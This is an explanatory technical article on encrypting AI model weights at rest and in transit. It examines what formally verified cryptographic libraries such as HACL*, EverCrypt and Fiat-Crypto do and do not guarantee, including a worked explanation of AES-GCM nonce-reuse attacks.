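# Formally Verified Cryptography for Storing, Unlocking and Moving AI Model Weights

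## How model weights are encrypted, and what a proof about code can establish

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and they account for most of the model's value. For the largest models, they take up a terabyte or more. An owner can keep the weights encrypted on disk and on the network, and let only chosen machines decrypt them. How well this protects the weights depends on the ciphers, which cryptographers have studied for decades, and on the software around them, which has had far less scrutiny. One way to check software is formal verification, in which engineers state mathematically what the code should do and a program checks a proof that the code does it. Several widely used cryptographic libraries have such proofs for part of their code, but much of the other software between an encrypted file and a running model has none.

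### Who wants encrypted weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from an American policy research organisation, explains that someone who steals a frontier model's weights doesn't need the computing power, data and methods required to rebuild the model. The thief needs only its architecture and enough money to run it, which RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted defences into five security levels. Level 2 already requires 256-bit encryption in storage, keys held in a key management system, and no plaintext weights on unencrypted channels. Level 4, which should stop most operations by leading state-sponsored groups, adds confidential computing, which makes the weights readable only inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a machine whose memory the hardware isolates from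 the host's operator and operating system. Level 5 adds formal verification of important hardware components. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next step, though RAND judged it not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

Developers have since taken up the idea. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a small trusted loader, the only program that handles decrypted weights, and a key server that releases keys only after checking which code the loader's machine is running. Anthropic presented this as early research. Not every AI chip supported confidential computing, so it still relied on its cloud providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. Other firms want encrypted weights for commercial reasons, because they run or sell models on hardware they don't own.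 NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which a model provider ships encrypted weights to an operator who can run the service but cannot read the model.

Model weights are better suited to encryption than most of what an AI laboratory wants to keep secret, because a weight file is a single digital object that can be encrypted with one key. Research know-how is harder to encrypt because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, it is spread over source code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

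### The path of one file

The steps below use a 1 TB weight file as an example. They follow the reference design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) for a server whose CPU and GPU both have trusted execution environments.

1. **Storage.** The file sits on disk as ciphertext, encrypted under a data key. Beside it sits the data key, itself encrypted under a wrapping key that stays inside a key service.
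2. **Network.** A server fetches the ciphertext, usually through TLS, the protocol that also secures web traffic.
3. **Key release.** The server sends the key service the encrypted data key and an attestation report, a hardware-signed statement of which code its trusted execution environment is running. The report also carries a fresh public key. If the report satisfies the service's policy, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again to that public key and sends it back.
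4. **Decryption.** Code inside the trusted execution environment decrypts the weights into CPU memory.
5. **Transfer to the GPU.** The same code encrypts the weights once more and sends them over a protected channel to the GPU, which decrypts them into its own memory.

Step 5 matters because models run on GPUs, and protecting only the CPU leaves the weights exposed in GPU memory, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* notes. In one variant that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the GPU obtains the data key itself and the CPU only passes ciphertext along.

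Steps 1 and 3 together make up envelope encryption. The key service handles a 32-byte key instead of a terabyte of weights, and the owner can change the wrapping key without re-encrypting the weights. Encrypting one key with another is called key wrapping, which NIST, the American standards institute, defines as protecting both the confidentiality and the integrity of keys.

With a key service in place, a thief can decrypt the weights by getting permission to use the key, without ever learning it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a model owner's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, edits the key policy and asks the service to decrypt them. The attack succeeds even though every cipher on the path works correctly. RAND's level 4 prevents this by requiring a key that the trusted execution environment generates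 and never releases, so a path with an outside key service, like the one above, does not meet it. Moving the key service inside the environment can be difficult, because some of these environments have no persistent storage for a key.

Encryption also does not protect weights while they are in plaintext on a running machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat full decryption as a requirement of inference, because homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on ciphertext, is not yet practical for large models. From step 4 onwards, protection depends on memory isolation and on what the loader's code releases. RAND therefore pairs encryption with narrow interfaces and limits on outgoing data. One of its level 3 options lets researchers run arbitrary code on the weights but caps the total output at, for example, less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year.

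### AES-GCM, and what a repeated nonce gives away

Most of the encryption on this path is likely to be AES-GCM, an authenticated encryption algorithm that hides the data and detects any change to the ciphertext. Preuß Mattsson, in *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)*, calls it the most widely used algorithm of its kind in the world. The standard is Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (2007), written for NIST.

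The underlying cipher, AES, scrambles blocks of 16 bytes. A key K picks one particular scrambling, AES_K, which looks random to anyone without K. GCM adds a nonce N, normally of 12 bytes, which must never repeat under the same key. It cuts the plaintext into blocks P₁, P₂, … and computes ciphertext blocks C₁, C₂, … and a 16-byte tag T:

```
Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES_K(N ‖ i+1)

T  = AES_K(N ‖ 1) ⊕ (X₁·Hᵐ ⊕ X₂·Hᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ Xₘ·H)     with H = AES_K(0)
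```

Here ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or (XOR) and ‖ joins the nonce to a 32-bit counter. The first equation is counter-mode encryption. AES encrypts only the nonce and counter, which produces a keystream of random-looking bytes, and GCM XORs this keystream with the message. The bracketed part of the second equation is GHASH, a polynomial over a finite field with 2¹²⁸ elements, evaluated at the secret point H. Its coefficients X₁ to Xₘ are any unencrypted data that the tag should also cover, then the ciphertext blocks, then a block that records the lengths. The receiver recomputes the tag T and rejects the message if the result differs from the tag it received.

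The counter also limits message size. With 32 bits, it can number 2³² − 2 blocks after the one reserved for the tag, or about 69 billion bytes. A 1 TB file therefore needs at least fifteen messages, each with its own nonce.

Now suppose that software encrypts two short messages, LOAD and STOP, under the same key and the same nonce. Both get the same keystream. If its first four bytes are A7 3C 90 E2, then in hexadecimal:

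| | Plaintext | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| LOAD | 4C 4F 41 44 | EB 73 D1 A6 |
| STOP | 53 54 4F 50 | F4 68 DF B2 |
| Exclusive-or of the two rows | 1F 1B 0E 14 | 1F 1B 0E 14 |

Because the keystream cancels, an eavesdropper who has only the ciphertexts can compute the last row, which is the exclusive-or of the plaintexts. If she knows or guesses that one message is LOAD, she can take the exclusive-or of LOAD and that row to get the other message, STOP. Guessing is often easy, since many files begin with a predictable header.

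The tags fare worse. Each message fits in one block and both have the same length, so subtracting one tag from the other (in this field, subtraction is again exclusive-or) removes every term except one:

```
T ⊕ T′ = (C ⊕ C′)·H²
```

The attacker knows every term in this equation except H. She finds H by dividing and then taking the square root, which is unique in this field. For any nonce N under which she has seen a valid message, she can then compute the remaining unknown, AES_K(N ‖ 1), and use it to compute a valid tag for any ciphertext under that nonce. With longer messages, the equation has a higher degree and may leave a few candidates for H to try. On the weight path, she could alter stored weights and step 4 would accept them.

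Dworkin warns that a repeated nonce may compromise GCM's security "almost entirely" and advises against deploying it unless something ensures that nonces are unique. One alternative is AES-GCM-SIV, described in a draft from the Internet Research Task Force. It tolerates nonce mistakes far better but runs at roughly two thirds of GCM's speed. The GCM standard is due for revision, but in July 2026 NIST had no draft and was still collecting views through its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

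### Four claims behind the word "verified"

An engineer who calls an AES-GCM library "verified" may mean any of four things, and proving one does not by itself prove the others.

Functional correctness means that the code returns the output its specification defines for every permitted input. For AES-GCM, the specification is the pair of equations above. A proof covers every permitted input, whereas tests can only sample them. If an arithmetic routine drops a carry on one input in several billion, years of testing can miss the bug.

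A library can compute correct ciphertexts and still read past the end of a buffer. Memory-safe code never reads or writes outside the objects it is allowed to access. Dodds (2022), in *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography*, which draws on five years of such projects at the verification company Galois, distinguishes incorrect results from memory errors by what an attacker gains. Incorrect results may expose the encrypted messages to attack, while an out-of-bounds write may let the attacker run code on the machine, which in step 4 holds the data key and the plaintext weights.

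Secret independence, which concerns timing, means that the code's branches and memory addresses do not depend on secret values. It needs its own proof because code can be functionally correct and memory-safe without it. For example, the textbook method of multiplying by H in GHASH starts with H in a register, shifts the register one bit at a time, and adds a constant whenever the bit that drops out is 1. If this is written with an `if`, it has both of those properties, but its running time depends on the bits of H, the value that an attacker needs for forgeries. A proof about source code may not be enough to establish secret independence. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, warns that compilers can turn branch-free source into machine code that branches.

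These three claims are about code, whereas cryptographic security proofs are about attackers and usually concern an algorithm or a protocol on paper. For GCM, the theorem is roughly that an attacker with limited time and a limited number of messages has only a very small probability of telling ciphertexts from random bytes or forging a tag, provided that AES behaves like a random permutation and no nonce repeats. If either of these assumptions fails, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the system. The two kinds of proof can also be joined. Dodds describes a four-layer proof for HMAC, another algorithm for detecting changes to messages. The top layer shows that the output is indistinguishable from random, and the bottom layer deals with the deployed code.

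Different tools establish these claims, which is one reason that code may have proofs of some but not others. *Formal Verification of Cryptographic Software at AWS* (Chapman, Petcher and colleagues, 2024) reports that Amazon's cloud division used Cryptol and SAW on its TLS library for functional correctness, CBMC for memory safety, and SideTrail for constant-time behaviour. Cryptographers write their security proofs in languages such as EasyCrypt. The paper leaves open how vendors should present the assumptions under all these proofs to customers and regulators.

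### A true proof inside a broken system

Here is a function that encrypts one piece of the weight file, with its contract:

```
encrypt_chunk(key, nonce, chunk, len, out)
    requires:  0 ≤ len ≤ 2³⁶ − 32
               chunk has len readable bytes
               out has len + 16 writable bytes, none shared with chunk
    ensures:   out = GCM(key, nonce, chunk)
```

The `requires` lines are the precondition, which the caller must meet. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which the function then guarantees. Suppose that engineers have proved, with a machine-checked proof, that the code meets this contract and is memory-safe. Another programmer writes the code that calls it:

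```
encrypt_file(key, file):
    counter = 0
    for each chunk in file:
        encrypt_chunk(key, counter, chunk, length(chunk), out)
        append out to storage
        counter = counter + 1
```

No nonce repeats within one file, but nonces can repeat across files encrypted with the same data key. Suppose a company encrypts its base model this way and later uses the same key for a fine-tuned version of the same size. The counter starts again at zero, so every chunk of the second file reuses a nonce from the first. Anyone who can read the stored files can then compute the exclusive-or of the two models. If the company ever publishes the base model, that person can recover the fine-tuned model exactly, without the key.

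Every call met the precondition, and every output was what GCM specifies. The proof still holds because it covers each call separately, while the flaw comes from the combination of two calls.

The specification consists of the contract and the GCM equations it refers to, and the people who write it can make mistakes. If they had specified the wrong starting value for GCM's counter, the proof would have shown only that the code matched the faulty specification. Bhargavan reports that the developers of HACL*, a large verified library, twice found bugs in its specifications and had to change both code and proofs.

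The verification boundary separates code with machine-checked proofs from code that people trust without them. Here it encloses `encrypt_chunk`. The loop in `encrypt_file` is outside it and is glue code, the unverified code that connects verified parts. Wrappers, parsers, drivers, error handling and configuration are usually glue code as well. In Bhargavan's experience over a decade of projects, bugs kept appearing in such code while large verified components stayed free of them.

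A caller can also break the precondition. If a program takes `len` from a damaged file header and passes −1, the proof does not cover the call, and the function may well access memory past the end of the buffer. Dodds gives a similar example, in which a function specified for positive inputs receives a negative one, and for this reason considers external specifications the riskiest part of a proof.

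Finally, the trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to apply to the running system. For `encrypt_chunk`, it includes the program that checked the proof, the compiler (if the proof is about source code) and the proof's description of the processor, such as what its AES instruction computes. Some proofs also hold only for fixed data sizes or a fixed number of loop iterations, as Dodds says of some of Galois's own.

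Engineers could put the counter inside the verified code and prove that it never gives out the same nonce twice under one key. This prevents a careless loop outside that code from reusing a nonce, as long as the counter survives a restart. If the counter is stored on disk and an administrator restores last week's backup, it will repeat old nonces, so the proof also depends on the storage system. Alternatively, the verified code could generate a new data key for each file, which envelope encryption makes easy. The counter can then safely restart at zero for each file, but the guarantee depends on the random number generator that produces the keys.

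## HACL* and EverCrypt: C and assembly generated from proofs

HACL* is a library of cryptographic algorithms whose developers wrote the code and its proofs together. EverCrypt builds on it and adds fast assembly code, including a verified AES-GCM. Both belong to Project Everest, which Microsoft Research began in 2016 and ran with Carnegie Mellon University and the French institute Inria. *Project Everest*, a 2026 retrospective by Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, describes the project's basic choice to write new software with proofs in mind instead of verifying existing programs.

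### From a specification to C

The engineers work in F*, a programming language whose types can contain logical conditions. F* turns these conditions into formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic theorem prover. If Z3 fails to prove one, either the code is wrong or the programmer needs to give Z3 another hint.

Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *HACL∗*, introduced the library in 2017 and explained the method with Poly1305, an algorithm that detects changes to a message. Like GHASH, Poly1305 evaluates a polynomial at a secret point, but it calculates with whole numbers modulo the prime 2¹³⁰ − 5. Its specification of addition takes one line. The code needs more, because a 130-bit number does not fit into a 64-bit register and has to be split over three of them, holding 44, 44 and 42 bits. In simplified form:

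```
specification:   add(x, y) = (x + y) mod (2¹³⁰ − 5)

code:            sum(a, b):
                     a[0] = a[0] + b[0]
                     a[1] = a[1] + b[1]
                     a[2] = a[2] + b[2]

    requires:    a and b are allocated and do not overlap
                 a[i] + b[i] < 2⁶⁴  for i = 0, 1, 2
    ensures:     nothing but a has changed
                 new value of a = add(old value of a, value of b)
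```

The specification uses mathematical integers of any size. The code uses Low*, a subset of F* limited to features that C also has, such as arrays and fixed-size integers.

To save time, the code never carries from one word to the next. A 64-bit word that starts with 44 bits has room for about a million additions, but a programmer who miscounts will get wrong results on rare inputs. The second `requires` line prevents this, since F* rejects any caller for which it cannot prove that the sums stay below 2⁶⁴. The conditions about allocation and what may change give memory safety, and the last line gives functional correctness. The programmer had to supply two intermediate facts for F* to prove that line, one about how remainders behave under addition.

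A tool called KaRaMeL (KreMLin in the older papers) then deletes the proofs and prints readable C. For the hash function SHA-256, a 25-page standard became a 70-line specification, and 622 lines of Low* code and annotations became 313 lines of C. The developers proved on paper that this translation preserves the program's behaviour, but they still have to trust the KaRaMeL program itself, along with F* and Z3.

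They also have to trust the 70 lines. F* specifications are executable, though slow, so the team tested them on the examples published with each standard. The SHA-256 examples left out some message lengths, such as 55 bytes, that would expose a padding mistake. Zinzindohoué and colleagues concluded that people still need to check specifications against the standard by reading them.

### Secret integers and optimising compilers

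HACL* also uses its types to enforce secret independence. Lengths, counters and array indexes are ordinary integers, while keys and intermediate cipher values are secret integers. Code can add, shift and combine secret integers bit by bit, but cannot divide them, test them in an `if`, or use them as array indexes. A program can turn an ordinary integer into a secret one, but not the reverse.

Take the textbook GHASH multiplication again, with V for the shifted register and R for the constant. With secret integers, F* rejects `if bit == 1`, because the type has no such comparison. The programmer has to find a way without a branch:

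```
bit  = V & 1
mask = 0 − bit
V    = (V >> 1) ⊕ (R & mask)
```

If the bit is 0, the mask is all zeros and the last line only shifts V. If the bit is 1, the subtraction wraps around to all ones and the last line shifts V and adds R. The processor executes the same instructions in both cases. The developers rely on a theorem that, if code passes this type check, an attacker who sees the outcome of every branch and the address of every memory access cannot distinguish two runs that differ only in their secrets. The theorem does not cover other leaks, such as power consumption.

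The guarantee against timing leaks applies to the C code that KaRaMeL prints. Most users then compile that code with GCC or Clang, which have to preserve the program's results but not its timing. An optimising compiler may turn masking that selects between two values into a branch.

In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) tested how often compilers introduce leaks. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six processor architectures with many versions of GCC and LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang. They then ran the programs in an emulator with different secret keys and compared the sequences of instructions and memory addresses. In 44,604 experiments, they found compiler-introduced leaks in several libraries, including some in code with verified source. HACL*'s developers were among those they notified. Programs for 64-bit Intel and Arm processors, which most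 servers use, had fewer problems than programs for other architectures. A secret-dependent branch does not always reveal anything useful to an attacker, and the method can miss leaks because it compares only a handful of runs.

The attacker may well be the operator of the machine that stores, unlocks or moves the weights. Schneider and colleagues point out that attackers who run code on the same device can now time their measurements to individual instructions. One remedy is a version of CompCert, a C compiler proved correct, that has been modified to preserve secret independence as well. The HACL* paper predicted that users who wanted speed would stay with GCC and Clang.

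### What EverCrypt adds

Verified assembly avoids this problem because an assembler does not optimise. Project Everest wrote its assembly in Vale, a language in which the engineer writes individual x64 instructions (for Intel and AMD processors) and attaches preconditions and postconditions to each procedure. F* proves that each procedure meets these conditions, using its model of how every instruction changes registers, flags and memory. A further analysis, itself verified, tracks secrets through the program and rejects code that branches on them. The instruction model is about 3,300 lines long and is part of the trusted base.

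EverCrypt combines C code and assembly in one library. Most software connects the two with unverified glue code. A C function passes named arrays, while the assembly expects addresses in particular registers, which differ between Windows and Linux. A single wrong declaration can break a program even when its C and assembly are both correct. In *EverCrypt*, Protzenko, Parno and colleagues therefore wrote a formal model of calls from C into assembly, with about 1,600 lines of supporting definitions, and checked 31 calls against it. Reviewers can study one general model instead of 31 separate wrappers.

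EverCrypt gives programs a single interface. When a program calls SHA-256, for example, the library runs either portable C or assembly that uses the processor's special SHA instructions. Both versions are proven to meet the same specification, so the choice cannot change the result. The program could still crash if the library used instructions that the processor lacks. Other cryptographic libraries have had this bug, and in some cases it crashed operating system kernels.

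Vale code lists the processor features it needs as preconditions. F* accepts a call to the fast SHA-256 code only if the calling code has established that the processor has the features that code needs. EverCrypt establishes this by running CPUID, an instruction that reports the processor's features, in routines that are also verified. A few hand-written lines, which specify for the C compiler whether the target is x64, are not verified, and Protzenko and colleagues warn that they need careful auditing.

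Programs written in C can still misuse this interface, for instance by passing a key of the wrong length. A buffer overflow anywhere in the same program can also expose the key. EverCrypt has no proof of cryptographic security for its ciphers, and its correctness proofs would not catch the repeated nonces in the `encrypt_file` loop.

### Which processors can run the verified AES-GCM

When Protzenko and colleagues published their paper in 2020, EverCrypt's AES-GCM existed only as assembly for x64 processors with three extensions. AES-NI carries out the steps of AES, PCLMULQDQ does the polynomial multiplication that GHASH needs, and AVX provides wider registers. Intel and AMD server processors have had all three for over a decade.

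The library had no portable C version of AES to fall back on. Software that computes AES without special instructions often looks up values in a table, at positions that depend on the key. Secret integers forbid such lookups, and Zinzindohoué and colleagues wrote that their method could not verify table-based AES.

The EverCrypt team planned to support Arm, but in February 2026 Bhargavan still described the library's verified assembly as code for Intel x64. A server with an Arm processor would therefore probably need another library or another cipher. HACL* has a fast cipher for Arm, which combines ChaCha20 and Poly1305 to provide authenticated encryption. *Building a Formally Verified High-Performance Multi-Platform Cryptographic Library in F∗* (Polubelova, 2022) presents verified versions of both algorithms for the vector instructions of Arm and Intel processors. The owner would have to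 choose this cipher when encrypting the weights, because it cannot decrypt files encrypted with AES-GCM.

EverCrypt's AES-GCM code for x64 is a Vale translation of the optimised code in OpenSSL, the most widely known cryptographic library. The OpenSSL code has a main loop of over 250 instructions, which handles six blocks at a time and mixes the instructions for encryption with those for GHASH to keep the processor busy. Passing tests is not enough to show that such code is secure. In 2013 an OpenSSL developer added a faster version that passed the standard tests but would have let an attacker forge any message. Someone noticed the flaw before the release. To make the proof manageable, the EverCrypt team first translated encryption and authentication separately, proved each correct, and then merged the two programs and their proofs by hand.

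The resulting code matched or beat OpenSSL's speed, so speed is no reason to prefer unverified AES-GCM on an x64 server. On a 3.6 GHz Intel Core i9-9900K, it took less than one processor cycle per byte for larger messages, more than six times as fast as the best earlier verified version. At that rate, one core encrypts over 3.6 billion bytes per second and could encrypt a 1 TB weight file in less than five minutes. Since the file has to be split into separate messages, sixteen cores could share the work and finish in under twenty seconds, if storage and memory kept up. The benchmark measured encryption, but decryption uses the same AES and GHASH computations and should take about as long.

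### Size and bug record

HACL*, which now includes EverCrypt, has grown to 245,000 lines of F* and Vale source, from which its tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. One piece of source can produce many programs. For example, the developers wrote a key derivation function once and need only one more line to generate a version for each hash function.

EverCrypt still took three person-years to design and verify, plus about one more for infrastructure, tests and improvements to F*. Bhargavan (2025), in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, counts three researchers and four doctoral students on HACL* and EverCrypt as a whole. He considers it too hard to verify the C and assembly that cryptographic engineers write for many platforms in a library such as OpenSSL. In his experience, proofs of memory safety alone take 90 percent of the time.

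Bhargavan has also published a record of reported bugs from 2017 to 2026. Apart from the two errors in specifications, most were in the C stubs, unverified support code that comes with KaRaMeL. The stubs total 1,800 lines, about one percent of the size of the generated library. Some of them handle the order in which a processor stores the bytes of a number, and users found mistakes in these when they ran the library on processors that the project's automatic tests did not cover.

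This account comes from one of HACL*'s creators, not an independent audit, and its list of HACL* bugs does not include the leaks that Schneider and colleagues reported. Still, verified code compares favourably with conventional code. OpenSSL's cryptographic library had 24 reported vulnerabilities between January 2016 and May 2019, and Protzenko and colleagues judge that proofs like theirs would have prevented all but one. But OpenSSL also supports many older algorithms that EverCrypt leaves out, and each additional algorithm can introduce bugs.

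### Who uses the code

Ahman and colleagues list Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and the WireGuard VPN among the current users. Each incorporates individual algorithms into otherwise unverified code.

| User | Algorithms from HACL* or EverCrypt |
|---|---|
| Firefox, through its library NSS | Curve25519 key exchange, ChaCha20-Poly1305 |
| Linux kernel and WireGuard | Curve25519 key exchange |
| Python | hash functions, HMAC |

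Firefox was the first of these, with version 57 in 2017. Python is the most recent large addition. In April 2025 Protzenko announced that it contained 15,000 lines of verified cryptography. As of June 2026, the source repository of CPython, the standard implementation of the language, includes HACL* code in its hashing module. For HMAC, Python uses the verified code only where OpenSSL's version is missing or switched off, so a Python program on a typical server may never run the verified version.

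AES-GCM does not appear in the table. A company that wants to use EverCrypt's version when loading weights would have to build it into the loader and write the code that supplies keys and nonces, reads the file and handles a failed authentication tag check.

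## Fiat-Crypto in BoringSSL: generated arithmetic for key exchange

Before a server can download encrypted weights over TLS, it must agree on a session key with the machine at the other end. TLS usually does this with an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them. Multiplying a point by a number means adding the point to itself that many times, which software does with shortcuts. Each side picks a secret number, multiplies an agreed point by it and sends the result. Each side then multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number. Both end up with the same point, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly compute from the two messages.

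The coordinates of these points are numbers of about 256 bits, and one key exchange takes thousands of multiplications of such numbers modulo a large prime. Fiat-Crypto, a project from MIT, generates code for this arithmetic. It combines a set of general algorithms with a compiler that specialises them for one prime. In *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* (2019), Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues proved both correct in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. The main user is BoringSSL, Google's fork of OpenSSL, which provides the cryptography in Chrome and Android.

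### One multiplication modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19

As with Poly1305, software has to split numbers of this size over several words, called limbs. Programmers used to write the steps by hand for each prime and word size, and mistakes in such code are hard to spot. In slides for their paper, Erbsen and colleagues quote a bug report about OpenSSL, where several code comments wrongly claimed that a step "doesn't overflow" and the first fix was also wrong.

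Curve25519 takes its name from its prime, 2²⁵⁵ − 19. On a 64-bit processor, the generated code holds a number x in five limbs of 51 bits:

```
x = x₀ + 2⁵¹·x₁ + 2¹⁰²·x₂ + 2¹⁵³·x₃ + 2²⁰⁴·x₄
```

Multiplying x by y gives 25 products of limbs, some with a weight of 2²⁵⁵ or more. The code can fold these back into the lower limbs without a division, because 2²⁵⁵ equals 19 modulo this prime. Five limbs of 51 bits make exactly 255 bits, so the split falls between two limbs and needs no extra work. The same method works in decimal with 97, which is 100 − 3. Replacing each of the 12 hundreds in 1234 with 3 and adding the remaining 34 gives 70, which is 1234 modulo 97.

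For example, x₂·y₃ has the weight 2¹⁰² · 2¹⁵³ = 2²⁵⁵, so 19·x₂·y₃ goes into the lowest limb. Doing this for all 25 products gives the result r:

```
r₀ = x₀y₀ + 19·(x₁y₄ + x₂y₃ + x₃y₂ + x₄y₁)
r₁ = x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + 19·(x₂y₄ + x₃y₃ + x₄y₂)
r₂ = x₀y₂ + x₁y₁ + x₂y₀ + 19·(x₃y₄ + x₄y₃)
r₃ = x₀y₃ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₃y₀ + 19·x₄y₄
r₄ = x₀y₄ + x₁y₃ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₁ + x₄y₀
```

Fiat-Crypto generates its arithmetic code from a general multiplication algorithm. The algorithm works on lists of pairs such as (2¹⁰², x₂), where the weight 2¹⁰² is a known constant and the limb x₂ is unknown until the program runs. It multiplies every pair in one list by every pair in the other, and the proof that this is correct takes a few lines and holds for any weights. The compiler then carries out every calculation that involves only constants, which removes the lists and weights and leaves a plain sequence of additions and multiplications.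 An earlier project that verified finished code needed 27 times as many assertions for multiplication modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19 as for multiplication modulo 2¹²⁷ − 1, although the algorithm is the same.

So far the proof is about integers of unlimited size. A further pass of the compiler, also proved correct, takes limits for the inputs and works out limits for every intermediate value. Suppose that each incoming limb is below 2⁵³, which leaves room for an addition or two without carrying:

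1. Each product of two limbs is below 2¹⁰⁶. The sum r₀ contains one plain product and four with a factor of 19, so it is below 77 · 2¹⁰⁶ and therefore below 2¹¹³. It fits into two 64-bit registers.
2. The code keeps the lowest 51 bits of r₀ and carries the rest, which is below 2⁶², into r₁. It continues in the same way up to r₄.
3. The carry out of r₄ has the weight 2²⁵⁵, so the code multiplies it by 19 and adds it to r₀. The new r₀ is again below 2⁶².
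4. One last carry from r₀ to r₁ leaves every limb at 51 bits or barely more.

If some value might not fit, the proof fails and Fiat-Crypto produces no verified code for that configuration.

The caller still has to keep the inputs within their limits. WireGuard's *curve25519-fiat32.h*, a version with ten smaller limbs, documents these limits. Multiplication returns limbs of at most 1.125 times their nominal size and accepts limbs of up to 3.375 times that size. A program may therefore add two results and multiply the sum, but the proof does not cover multiplying a sum of four. The file uses different C types for numbers within the smaller and larger limits, so a compiler can catch this mistake.

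P-256, the other widely used curve, has the prime 2²⁵⁶ − 2²²⁴ + 2¹⁹² + 2⁹⁶ − 1, which suits this method badly. For this prime, Fiat-Crypto uses four full 64-bit limbs and Montgomery reduction, which clears the low digits instead of folding back the high ones. In the decimal example, adding 78 · 97 to 1234 gives 8800 without changing the value modulo 97. Dropping the two zeros leaves 88, which is 1234 divided by 100 modulo 97. The algorithm stores all numbers in a scaled form that makes up for the extra division. Erbsen and colleagues' version was the first fast implementation of P-256 with a correctness proof.

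### What the proof leaves to trust

HACL* depends on F* and Z3 being correct, whereas Fiat-Crypto depends only on Coq's much smaller proof checker and short statements of what the code computes. But its main proof stops before the C code, which an unverified printer produces. In BoringSSL's *curve25519* commit, which added the first generated code to the library, the printer was a Python script. According to the notes in BoringSSL's directory of generated code, the developers also edit some of the files by hand, for instance to use each platform's own way of adding with carry.

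The C compiler must also be correct. When Erbsen and colleagues first ran their P-256 code, it returned wrong results because GCC 7.1.1 had miscompiled it, and Clang 4.0 crashed on it. The generated source code is secret independent, but a compiler may undo this, as it may with HACL*'s C code.

### From Coq to Chrome

On an Intel laptop processor, multiplying a point on Curve25519 took 152,195 cycles with the best generated code, compared with 151,586 for the fastest handwritten assembly and 154,982 for HACL*. The generated code gained part of its speed by calculating (19·a)·b instead of 19·(a·b), because 19·a still fits into one word. The team proved that this change does not affect the result.

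BoringSSL's maintainers adopted Fiat-Crypto's Curve25519 code after an early version convinced them, and it shipped in Chrome 64. They later generated a new 64-bit version without consulting Fiat-Crypto's developers and combined it with handwritten lookup tables. The result was more than twice as fast as the assembly it replaced. Generated P-256 code followed in Chrome 65. Erbsen and colleagues estimated that by 2019 about half of the HTTPS connections opened by browsers worldwide used their arithmetic.

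Other projects have copied Fiat-Crypto's code. Biesheuvel sent the Linux kernel's developers a patch whose 64-bit Curve25519 code comes from HACL* and whose 32-bit code comes from Fiat-Crypto, both modified to suit the kernel. The MCUboot bootloader adopted BoringSSL's version through Trusted Firmware's *Add third_party/fiat from boringssl*.

The generated P-256 code was slower, taking at best 1,143 cycles to add two points, about twice as long as OpenSSL's assembly, and BoringSSL kept that assembly as an option for servers. Later work has narrowed the gap. *Formalization of security*, a survey from 2026, describes combining Fiat-Crypto with CryptOpt, a program that searches for faster instruction sequences. A verified checker then confirms that each sequence computes the same function as the original. BoringSSL includes assembly from CryptOpt, and its developers ran the checker again after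 editing the files by hand. The code that decides whether the processor supports the necessary instructions is also handwritten, whereas EverCrypt has proofs for this step.

The generator has also become faster. In 2019, Coq timed out on a few larger primes. *Accelerating Verified-Compiler Development with a Verified Rewriting Engine* (2022) reports a new compiler that runs 10 to 1,000 times as fast and produces essentially the same code.

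### Where the proofs stop in BoringSSL

Field arithmetic (addition and multiplication modulo the prime) is the lowest of several layers. The table covers the portable C code.

| Layer | P-256 | Curve25519 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic modulo the prime | generated, with proofs | generated, with proofs |
| Adding and doubling points | generated, with proofs, by July 2025 | handwritten |
| Multiplying a point by a secret number | handwritten | handwritten |
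| Input checks and programming interface | handwritten | handwritten |

For years, BoringSSL's code for adding P-256 points was handwritten C. Fiat-Crypto's developers had copied its formulas into Coq (now called Rocq) and proved them correct, but those proofs did not cover timing or memory layout. BoringSSL's *Import Bedrock code for P-256 point double, add* replaced this code with C translated from Bedrock2, a small language that lets programmers write Rocq proofs about their code, including its use of memory. In the benchmarks, key exchange became about 10 percent faster and signing 3.5 percent slower. A July 2025 version of BoringSSL includes the new files.

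Handwritten wrappers copy each point's three coordinates into one array and back for the new function, and a handwritten file whose name includes the words "unverified platform" supplies basic operations such as copying memory. At first BoringSSL used the new function only where it did not use its separate P-256 assembly, so a server could run P-256 without executing the function. BoringSSL's *Replace most of P-256 assembly code with C* has since removed much of that assembly. After the change, key exchange ran at almost the same speed on 64-bit Intel and AMD processors but took about 12 percent longer in full builds on 64-bit Arm. The developers did not state how much of the new C code has proofs.

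Timing also depends on the caller. The usual formula for adding two points fails if they are the same point, so the code has to check for this case and double the point instead, which changes how long the verified function takes. BoringSSL's developers had argued in a comment on the old code that this case never occurs during a single point multiplication, so neither key exchange nor signing leaks anything. If they are right, the timing difference is harmless, but their argument is about the handwritten loop that calls the verified function.

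An earlier version of the check did leak information. Schrammel and Weiser reported that it tested several values with C operators that stop as soon as the result is known, so its timing could reveal intermediate values. The BoringSSL commit *Avoid leaking intermediate states in point doubling special case* fixed this in both the C code and the assembly.

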